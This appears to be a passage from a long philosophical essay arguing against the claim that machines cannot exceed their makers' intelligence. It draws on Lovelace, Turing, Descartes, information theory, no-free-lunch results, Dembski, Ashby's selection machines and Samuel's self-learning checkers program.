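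Poe was right that there was a man in the box, and he worked out how the man might have stayed hidden. He could lean forward when he heard the key in the back door, then let his legs down behind the drawer once Maelzel had pulled it out. In the original printing, *Maelzel's Chess Player* in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe also suspects that mirrors made the machinery look more crowded than it was. But his proof fails. Yudkowsky, in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, calls it amazingly sophisticated for its time, "and it is still entirely wrong". He credits Poe with noticing that chess is hard for a computer because a game can develop in a huge number of ways. But a machine does not have to know what its opponent will do. The legal moves in any position are as fixed as the rules of addition, so a program can examine each one, then each possible reply, and so on for as long as it has time. When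 the opponent moves, it starts again from the new position.

Poe also maintained that a genuine chess machine would always win, and he counted the automaton's occasional defeats as evidence that a man was inside. He thought that once an inventor had found out how to make a machine play chess, making it unbeatable would only require extending the same principle. So although Poe thought a machine could not play chess, he did not hold the limit claim in its usual form, because he believed that a machine that could play would beat everyone, including its inventor.

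Ada Lovelace was more careful in the notes she added in 1843 to her translation of a paper by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose computer that Babbage designed but never built. She warned readers against overrating the engine and then underrating it once they were disappointed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

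She thought the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. Her main example is a method for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. The engine would use each number to calculate the next, and twenty-five instruction cards would be enough to calculate as many as anyone wanted. She also expected it to be more reliable than people. Astronomers had published competing calculations of about 295 coefficients for irregularities in the moon's motion, which agreed exactly on only 101 and disagreed on the sign of fourteen.

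Lovelace therefore accepted that a machine could outperform people, and denied only that it could find the method. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a pioneering draughts program, still insisted in 1960 that nothing comes out of a computer that people have not put in.

### Containing an ability

Lovelace's wording is clearer than the causal argument about what a machine's ability requires of people. They must know a procedure to instruct the engine, but they need not be able to carry it out themselves. So the claim that makers must "contain" a machine's ability could mean that they can do what it does, that they know how it could be done, or only that they can build it.

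The word "contains" suits quantities, since a litre of water cannot fill a two-litre bottle. Abilities are different, because a teacher who teaches a child to read can still read just as well afterwards. A cause can also produce an ability it lacks, as when a whetstone, which cannot slice bread, sharpens a knife that can.

A defender of the principle can answer that the whetstone contains sharpness eminently. But a whetstone is not a higher kind of knife, so this can only mean that it has whatever it takes to make things sharp. On that reading, a cause can produce only what it is able to produce, which is true of everything and doesn't help an engineer work out what he can build. If the cause must instead have the ability in the ordinary sense, the principle is informative but false. The limit claim needs a meaning between these two, and I know of no way to specify one under which a whetstone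 can sharpen a knife but a programmer cannot build a better chess player than himself.

The third premise has a separate problem. Descartes's principle is about the total cause, and it has to be, because part of a cause often produces more than it contains. A spark can burn down a forest, but nearly all the heat comes from the wood and the air. The people who make a machine are also only part of the cause of what it does. A chess program's strength depends partly on the rules of chess, the speed of its processor and, if it learns, the games it has played. Even if the principle about total causes were sound, it would not limit a machine's intelligence to that of its makers.

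### Pupils, children and natural selection

Some pupils surpass their teachers. If none could, mathematics would have slowly declined since Euclid, because each generation could at best equal the one before and some knowledge would be lost along the way. One could reply that a teacher does not supply the whole of a pupil's mind, since the pupil was already intelligent before the lessons and adds thoughts of his own. That is true, but it concedes that the people who instruct something need not limit what it can do. Anyone who thinks machines are still limited by their instructors has to explain why a machine could not add something in the same way.

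Parents come closer than teachers to being the whole cause of a mind, yet they regularly have children cleverer than themselves. In his Technium essay *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks how many great men were greater than their fathers. Descartes could keep the principle despite such cases because he held that parents only prepare the matter of a child's body, and that whatever produced Descartes himself as a thinking thing must itself think. But this answer required him to make God the cause of every human mind.

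In the second set of objections to the *Meditations*, collected by the friar Marin Mersenne, critics gave Descartes a harder example. They argued that sun, rain and earth produce flies, even though none of them is alive. Descartes replied that flies have no perfection that lifeless things lack, or that if they do, it came from some further cause. The critics were wrong about flies, which hatch from eggs. But the reply shows why the principle is hard to refute with examples, since whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, a defender can add another cause.

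The modern version of this objection is based on natural selection, and it is much stronger. Selection has no intelligence, yet over about four billion years it turned single cells into people who can do algebra. Kelly calls the making of something greater than its maker "up-creation", and thinks there are only two ways to understand it. Either the extra ability really is new, or it came from a greater intelligence behind the universe.

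Many theists take the second view without rejecting any biology. They regard natural selection as the means God used, in which case the total cause of human intelligence includes an infinite mind and the principle still holds. But if God is part of the total cause of everything, he is part of the total cause of computers too. God would contain more intelligence than any computer, so the principle would not limit computers to the human level.

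Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing, made a related point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He told people who said that only an immortal soul can think that they were restricting God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. He added that people who built thinking machines would be no more irreverent than people who have children, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". A theist can still believe that God would never give a machine a soul, but needs a theological reason, because the principle about causes does not supply one.

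Supporters of intelligent design, who think that living things show evidence of a designer, reject the example itself. They deny that unguided variation and selection could have produced minds. The biological evidence is against them. Living animals have eyes at nearly every stage between a patch of light-sensitive cells and an eye with a lens, and few biologists think that brains need a different kind of explanation. Someone who dismisses this evidence on the ground that the lesser cannot produce the greater is assuming the principle in dispute. Even if intelligent design were true, one case of a maker greater than what he made would not show that every maker must be.

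William Dembski, a leading supporter of intelligent design, has also argued that conservation of information limits what any search process can find, though this argument is more about information than about causes. In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, he says he has no strict proof that AI is impossible. He argues that each success in AI solves one well-defined problem, while intelligence requires something that can choose the right method for any situation, and that nobody has any idea how to build it. He quotes Descartes, who called reason a universal instrument. But Dembski was writing when he could still call machine translation a dud. A single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems without anyone choosing a separate algorithm for each, which is a good part of what he said was missing.

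Natural selection disproves the claim that a lesser cause can never produce a greater mind, but it does not prove that people can produce one. Kelly points out that a frog has some intelligence and will never design a better mind than its own, and that people may be in the same position without knowing it. We can imagine a superior mind only vaguely, and imagining one is much easier than building one. The Technium describes the record of AI as "negative and bleak", with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as a faint sign of promise. That assessment is now out of date, but the logical point still holds. How far people can go depends on their methods and cannot be determined from a general principle about causes.

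### Turing's answers to Lovelace

Turing discusses Lovelace's objection twice in his 1950 paper. He first agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that a machine could think for itself, but that this does not show it is impossible. He adds that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible.

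Turing then considers the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asks who can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. This is fair, but it only puts people and machines in the same position. He prefers a version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise, because he can answer it from experience. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he writes. He says this is mostly because he hurries his calculations of what they will do and makes mistakes.

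A machine's ability to surprise people is weak evidence of intelligence, since a leaking roof can also surprise its owner, and Turing's surprises seem to have come from his own carelessness. He expects the critic to say that the surprise reflects a creative act by the person and not by the machine, and he replies that the same is true when the surprise comes from a book or another person. His better point is that people find the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were so, anyone who knew Euclid's axioms would already know his theorems. A program's result may follow strictly from its instructions and still be something its author did not know and could not have worked out.

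According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1950s program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, all of which people already knew. In the 1970s two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, which people had failed to prove unaided for more than a century. Parts of the proof are too complex for a person to check without a computer. Lovelace could have accepted this, since the mathematicians had devised the method.

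Turing's main answer is a machine that ends up using a method nobody devised. He estimated that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, if they threw nothing away. As a quicker way, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one "child machine", see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, the changes to mutation and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it.

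The teacher would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did before a punishment. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed" by the end, so the machine would also need to take instructions given in some kind of language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

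He also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, which answers Lovelace. The makers of a child machine know how to order it to learn, so her sentence remains true in a sense. But they do not know how to order it to do what it eventually learns, and they may not be able to do it themselves. If she meant only that people must write the first program, she was right about every computer so far, but that does not imply a limit on how good the program can become.

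Turing said that he had no very convincing positive arguments that a child machine would work, but he offered a comparison that resembles the spark in the forest. An idea that someone puts into a machine usually has a small effect and dies away, like a neutron entering a small pile of uranium. If the pile is large enough, one neutron sets off a reaction that keeps growing. Some human minds respond to an idea in that way, producing a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could do the same.

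### Other arguments for a limit

Writers who defend the limit claim often add arguments that have nothing to do with causes or makers. These arguments, if sound, would apply equally to a computer that nobody had made. Some of them bear only on whether machines can think at all, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from whether machine intelligence can reach or surpass the human level.

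In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no machine can match people's judgement on every mathematical question. By the theorem, any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas thought that a person can see that one of these is true, while a machine that works by that system cannot. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Turing had already replied that nobody has shown that people are free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all. Dembski also rejects the argument, though he would like its conclusion to be true. He says that people find these statements for systems they can examine from outside,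 and that computers can be programmed to do the same, but that nobody can examine their own mind in that way. Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, a machine could still exceed people in general intelligence, which does not require being better at everything.

John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer does not understand anything just by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following a rule book so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, though he understands nothing he writes. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle's argument does not rule out tools exceeding people in any of the four senses, since the room could give better advice than anyone outside it and still understand none of it.

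Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people cope with everyday situations through bodily skill and a familiarity with the world that they could never write down as rules. If so, a machine that works by explicit rules cannot exceed people in everyday judgement, or therefore in general intelligence. Early attempts to write common sense into programs went roughly as he predicted. The main reply is that neural networks learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules, and that engineers can give a machine a body. Dreyfus's argument therefore applies much better to the AI of the 1970s than to machines in general.

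Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest of these arguments in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no mathematical model of such a system can be accurate enough to reproduce its abilities in a computer. If they are right, no computer will exceed people in general intelligence. Computers could still exceed people at particular tasks, and people could still become dependent on them.

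The main reply is that a machine can do what a brain does without copying it, just as Deep Blue did not copy Kasparov's. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that past data is a poor guide to the new situations people keep meeting, but people also have only the past to learn from. Turing answered a simpler objection of this kind, that a digital computer cannot imitate the nervous system because nerves do not work in discrete steps. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that has continuously moving parts and gives slightly varying answers. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for pi, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and someone who saw only the answers would find it very hard to tell the machines apart.

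## Whether a program can yield more than was put into it

With suitable definitions of information, mathematicians can prove something very close to Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a computer that people have not put in. But these definitions come from the theories of communication and computation and do not measure skill, so the proofs restrict what a program can do much less than they seem to.

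### Two theorems about information

In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon defined information as a reduction in uncertainty. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and learning which of sixteen equally likely squares hides a prize gives four, because finding the prize takes four yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining squares. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that Y gives about X.

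The data processing inequality applies when someone calculates a third thing, Z, from Y alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Let X be a car's number plate, Y a blurred photograph of it, and Z a copy that software has sharpened. If a 3 and an 8 would have left exactly the same blur, no amount of sharpening will reveal which was on the car. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inequality also covers processing that involves randomness, so having the software guess doesn't help.

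Shannon's measure depends on probabilities, so it is of little use for measuring a single text on its own. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, now called its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of pi also have very low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records of that length. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least eleven bits shorter than itself.

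The second theorem says that

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c,

where f is any function a computer can calculate, and c depends on f but not on x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that prints x and attach a program for f. The combined program prints f(x), and it is longer than the first only by the length of the program for f and a few bits to join the two.

A program that receives no input and uses no randomness therefore cannot print anything more complex than itself, give or take a constant. If a programmer writes ten thousand bits of instructions, the output can contain at most about ten thousand bits of information, so Samuel was right about this kind of information.

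### What a short program can contain

Complexity of this kind has little to do with skill. A page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, while perfect play at a game can have very low complexity. A few pages of code are enough for a program that contains the rules of checkers (draughts in Britain), follows every line of play to the end and picks the best move. The theorem allows such a program to beat every human player, including its author, and the only obstacle is that it would take far too long to move.

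Factoring shows the same thing in an example small enough to check by hand. The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. A number determines its prime factors, so by Shannon's measure someone who already has 8051 gains zero bits on hearing them. Yet most people who read "8051" do not know its factors. They could try dividing by each prime in turn and would succeed with the twenty-third, 83. Or they might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Either way they learn something without receiving a message from outside. No known method can factor a suitably chosen number of several hundred digits on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on this.

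*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports a much longer calculation of the same kind. The rules of checkers fit on a page and fix the result of perfect play, but the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team, at the University of Alberta, started in 1989 and worked backwards from the end of the game. They worked out the value of every position with one piece, then two, and so on, using the values they already had. By 1996 they had reached eight pieces, and they stopped because the rest was too hard. When they began again in 2001, computers had improved so much that the first seven years' work now took a month. By 2005 they knew the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

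A second set of programs worked forwards from the opening until the lines they needed reached this database. They searched roughly 10¹⁴ positions and could ignore the rest. To show that a player could at least draw, for example, they needed to find only one move that saved him from losing and could skip his alternatives. Checkers turned out to be a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. But the team also had a strategy that never loses with either colour. When they compared its main lines with published human analysis, the only errors they found were unimportant ones in the human analysis.

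It helps to separate the information a person has in principle, which includes everything that follows from what he already knows, from the knowledge he can reach in the time available. Turing's complaint about Lovelace's objection was that people confuse the two. Both theorems limit information in principle. By that standard, whoever first wrote down the rules had already put in the solution, and Schaeffer's team contributed nothing in eighteen years. The limit claim is about the knowledge a person can reach in time, since a player who needs a billion years to find the right move will still lose the game.

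### Information for an observer with limited time

Neither theorem accounts for how long a calculation takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that a particular kind of observer can use. By this measure, computation can create information, contrary to the data processing inequality. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which increases the usable information in a message because a reader who could not break the code can now understand the text.

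Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks to him like noise. They describe data in two parts, a program P that predicts the data and a code for whatever the program fails to predict. The program must run within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits and the second term is the average length of the code. They call the length of the best program the "epiplexity" of the data, from "epistemic complexity", and the length of the code its time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails even odds and leaves everything else to the code. A simple repeating pattern has almost none either, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Data with high epiplexity needs a long program, which means that there is a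 lot to learn from it.

With these definitions, a deterministic program can produce more information than went into it. The simplest case is a pseudorandom generator, which might stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a million bits. By Shannon's measure the output still contains 256 bits of information, but for an observer with too little time to work back to the seed, it contains nearly a million. The proof of this assumes that some functions are easy to calculate and very hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The generator also adds only noise, which nobody can study to become more skilful.

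The experiments are more relevant because they concern structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, which all change together at every step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of the rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 gives a periodic pattern, which the models learned almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30 but kept improving throughout training on rule 54, for which the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs were practically the same length and did the same amount of computing, but only one produced much that a model could learn.

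Patterns called gliders move across the rows in rule 54 and collide. In a further experiment, a model that had to predict the final row in one go appeared to learn more about such patterns as it was given more compute. Past a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the steps one at a time did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this model had found the short rule itself. Knowledge of gliders is useful only to an observer without enough compute to simulate every step. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time would not need opening theory.

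A model can also learn a method that the program producing its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on detective stories. A reader who can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the evidence, whereas the author may have chosen a murderer and written the clues to fit. In their experiment, a program generates a sequence of symbols by looking up each probability in a table, and the models see only part of that table. The models reached an accuracy possible only by using the visible part and estimating the hidden part from the sequence so far.

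The easier of the two methods for estimating epiplexity is not rigorous and typically gives figures several times as large as the other's, though the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that high epiplexity does not guarantee a useful skill. In one test they trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first is harder, because the model has to infer how the position arose, and it gave higher epiplexity. The models trained this way were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

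A defender of the limit claim could fairly object that this work redefines information so that programs can create it, and the classical theorems still hold. But the limit claim compares machines with people, who have limited time, and the newer definitions are the appropriate ones for that comparison. They show that conservation of information in the classical sense can't prevent a machine from exceeding its makers, though not that any particular machine will.

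### No free lunch

A better mathematical argument for a limit starts from the difficulty of searching. If three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, there are eight possible arrangements. Someone opens the first box and finds a 1. Four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a 1 in two of them. If all eight arrangements were equally likely, he has learned nothing about which box to open next, and no way of choosing is better than any other.

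The no-free-lunch theorems extend this to searching and learning in general. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that searches for a low point by going downhill does no better, on average over all these problems, than one that goes uphill. Even preferring the method that has worked best so far has no justification that holds for all problems.

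The no-free-lunch theorems cannot show that a machine must fall short of its maker, because they apply to people too. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist's way of guessing does no better than any other method. That average also includes an enormous number of problems that nobody has. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods perform equally over a set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a problem's values among its possible answers always gives another problem in the set. They consider this unlikely for the kinds of problem that matter in practice. For example, a relief map of the Alps, cut into small squares and shuffled, would not look like any mountain range.

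Goldblum and colleagues make a similar point with Kolmogorov complexity. Nearly all possible data sets are incompressible, and no method can learn from those, but real data sets compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Networks built to recognise images did well on tables of data about airline delays and other subjects, which have no spatial structure. Wolpert cautions that showing the world is not random does not by itself show which method to use, because a method does well only if it suits the problems it is used on.

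### Where a search gets its information

William Dembski, the supporter of intelligent design, asks how anyone comes to have a suitable method. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) measure the help that a search receives. If a blind guess succeeds with probability p and an assisted search with probability q, the assistance provides log₂(q/p) bits of what they call "active information". In their example, the target is the bottom right corner of a four-by-four grid, so p is 1/16. Suppose a searcher has two hints and no reason to prefer either. One is that the target is in the right-hand column, and the other is that it is in the bottom three rows. If he picks a hint at random and then a square that fits it, his chance of success is half of 1/4 plus half of 1/12, or 1/6, so the hints provide about 1.4 bits. If the target had been in the bottom left corner, the same hints would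 have made him less likely to find it than a blind guess.

Good hints also need a source. Dembski and Marks prove that if we choose a search method at random from all possible methods, the difficulty of finding a good one grows exponentially with the active information we want from it. They write that programmers who know about the problem typically supply this information. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski compares the conservation of information to the second law of thermodynamics, as a law about what cannot happen. According to the title of the monograph he summarises there, search processes only redistribute existing information.

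The mathematics does not require the information to come from the maker. According to Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), Dembski's principle is that any system that solves a complex problem must contain the information it needs "or have access to" it. A metal detector has such access. Suppose one coin is buried in a field of 1,024 equal squares. A blind guess has one chance in 1,024 of finding it, so a detector that always finds it supplies ten bits of active information. The detector's maker has never seen the field. He had to know that coins are metal and how metal disturbs a magnetic field, but this knowledge gives him none of those ten bits.

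Tests and experiments do the same for a computer program. A chemist can write a program that tries a thousand compounds on a bacterium and keeps the ones that kill it. The chemist supplies the test, but its results come from the bacteria, so the program can learn more than its author knew. The data processing inequality does not prevent this, because it applies only to calculations from existing data. A second photograph of the car would also add new data, and may show whether the plate has a 3 or an 8.

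In some searches the program does not need the outside world either, because its author can recognise a good answer without being able to find one. *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a post on the Peaceful Science forum, recalls a dispute about a genetic algorithm, a program that finds solutions by variation and selection. Sal Cordova had insisted that the algorithm only repeated what its programmer had put in, but he could not find the solution it found. His failure proves little about a law of information, but it shows that a person can know what counts as a solution and still be unable to find one.

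Dembski can still ask where the chemist got such a good method, since almost none of the possible methods would work. But the chemist learned from teachers and failed experiments, in a world where similar compounds often behave alike, so he did not choose at random from all possible methods. If Dembski then asks why the world is so regular, he is asking about the origin of the universe, and any answer would apply to the chemist as much as to his program.

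## How a machine can outplay its designer: Ashby, Samuel and Wiener

A chemist's program can find a drug its author had never heard of because it uses the results of tests on bacteria. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, argued in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* that a chess-playing machine could improve its judgement in a similar way. Seven years later Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, reported that his checkers program had learned to play better than he did. Norbert Wiener took the program as a warning, but Samuel published a reply saying that Wiener was wrong.

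### Ashby's question

Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could come to form better judgements than its designer, so he excluded machines that win by brute calculation. A player who looks three moves ahead could build a machine that looks five moves ahead but judges positions exactly as he does. It would probably beat him without judging positions any better.

Ashby proposed a chess machine that gets its rules of play from a random source, which could be as simple as the clicks of a Geiger counter. The machine plays by each rule and records whether it wins or loses. It keeps the rules that do well, drops the others and tries new ones. The designer has to build in a way of telling a won game from a lost one, but that takes no skill at chess.

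The editors' introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, sums up his conclusion that a machine that can use its own experience may eventually show more design than its designer gave it. He reasoned that the machine's true designer is that person together with the environment that sends it information.

Ashby defended the idea in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, doubted that randomness could add any information. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said a systematic search would work just as well.

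Both were largely right. Noise contains no information about chess, so everything the machine learns must come from the results of its games. A systematic search can even be quicker than a random one. If a designer can list a thousand rules, one of which is good, a machine that works down the list will find the good one within a thousand trials. A machine that draws from the list at random will try some rules more than once, and after a thousand draws it has only a 63 per cent chance of having found the good one.

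Neither objection weakens Ashby's conclusion. A designer who writes out a thousand rules still does not know which one is good, and the machine identifies it. Randomness mainly helps to answer critics who suspect the designer of planting the winning rule. It is also useful when nobody can list the candidate rules, or when the good ones might all be at the end of the list.

### How long the search takes

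Suppose one random rule in a thousand is good. The chance that the machine finds no good rule in 3,000 random trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A trial may take many games, because a bad rule sometimes wins. If the machine needs a hundred games to judge each rule, 3,000 trials take 300,000 games. A person playing ten games a day would need about eighty-two years to play that many.

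Now suppose that a good rule has ten parts, and that a random guess gets each part right one time in ten. The chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion, so the machine would need about thirty billion trials to have the same 95 per cent chance of success. If it can test each part separately, it needs only about fifty trials per part, or 500 altogether.

Ashby gave a more extreme example in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the same chapter reprints. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable computer could try them all. Someone who could find the right setting for each component separately would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second.

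Much therefore depends on whether the parts are separable. Ashby thought chess was unusually difficult in this respect, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position. He expected social and economic problems to be easier, since their variables often fall into groups that have little effect on one another. His own examples suggest otherwise. He imagines asking how much coal a country should produce compared with oil, how much it should invest in heavy industry and how much more skilled workers should earn than unskilled ones. Anyone who changes the pay of skilled miners will soon have to reconsider how much coal to produce.

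### An amplifier for intelligence

Ashby wanted the machine for serious purposes. He thought that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding, and that waiting for a genius to manage it was hopeless, because intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but engineers made far more progress once James Watt had shown them how to use steam. A modern workman may control a thousand horsepower, ten thousand times what his muscles supply. Ashby calculated that an "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. (An IQ only compares a person with other people, so this number has no real meaning.)

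Ashby reduced intelligence to selection. He pointed out that ideas are easy to produce. He calculated that if the turns of a colliding air molecule are read as the digits of a code, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may also write it by accident, but will write false versions just as readily. As children learn mathematics, they stop writing the false versions, so in Ashby's view they become less productive and more selective.

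Ashby then took up the claim that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He replied that medieval engineers could have said the same about strength, because no system of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by using his own small power to shovel coal, which supplies the much larger power the factory needs. Energy is conserved both when he shovels and when the coal burns.

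Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates thousands of stones from the soil without the gardener choosing any of them individually. In another of Ashby's examples, a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone Green rather than Brown, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

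The example is less impressive than it sounds, because looking up a number in an alphabetical list takes very little intelligence. Counting the options that someone rejects does not measure how hard it was to reject them. But the example does answer the argument about designers, because the man did not need to know Green's number. Other people had put it in the directory.

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. If someone changed the settings so that the needles no longer stayed in the middle, the machine tried new settings from a table of random numbers until they did. The table provided about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby did not know in advance which of them would work. But he chose the goal of keeping the needles in the middle, and the Homeostat could not change it.

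The same is true of the social machine Ashby had in mind. As an example, he asks it for an organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A government could meet the first condition by conscripting everyone without a job. The machine would stop searching once it had met all three, whatever else had gone wrong.

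### Samuel's checkers program

Ashby had described how a machine might exceed its designer's judgement. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel said that a program running on an IBM 704 computer had done so.

In the opening, the program usually looks at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty if the players are about to capture pieces. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with the lowest score. It typically takes about thirty seconds to make a move.

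Most of its judgement is in the score. The program measures features of the position, such as which side has more pieces or more freedom to move. It multiplies each feature f by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Suppose the program uses only two features, its lead in pieces (weight 8) and its lead in available moves (weight 1). Move A wins a piece but leaves the program with two fewer available moves than its opponent, so it scores 8 − 2 = 6. Move B keeps the pieces level and leaves the program with three more available moves than its opponent, so it scores 3. The program plays A. If the second weight then doubles to 2, A scores 8 − 4 = 4 and B scores 6, so the program plays B. It looks no further ahead and calculates no faster, so this is the kind of change Ashby was asking about.

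The program adjusts most of the weights itself. It compares its score for a position with the score it gets a turn later, when it looks ahead from the new position. The later score is usually more reliable because it takes account of more of the game. If move A's position scored 6 and the later score is only 1, the first score was too high, and the program gradually gives more weight to features that had counted against the position, in this example freedom to move. Samuel noted that if the scores became perfectly accurate, using them would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of every game.

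Samuel also had the program play against itself, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel treated three failures to win as a sign that Alpha's learning had gone wrong, and had the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. He had written a list of thirty-eight features, of which the program used sixteen at a time, replacing those that seemed to contribute least.

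This is close to Ashby's scheme, but very little in it is random. The program mostly corrected its weights in the direction of the error, much as Wiesner might have recommended.

In the first series of twenty-eight games, the program played extremely poorly at first. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned how to win with two kings against one. Samuel reports that a computer can learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener later gave the time as ten to twenty hours, but Samuel is the better authority on his own program.

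Samuel knew less about checkers than he would have liked. He had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use, and he had found some useful features, unrelated to ordinary checkers theory, more or less by accident. He also refused to give the program standard openings because he wanted to find out what it could learn.

But Samuel did fix the weight for the lead in pieces, because otherwise the program could have made all its scores agree without learning to play well. It could have done so by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board. If he had reversed the sign of this weight, the program would have got better at giving its pieces away.

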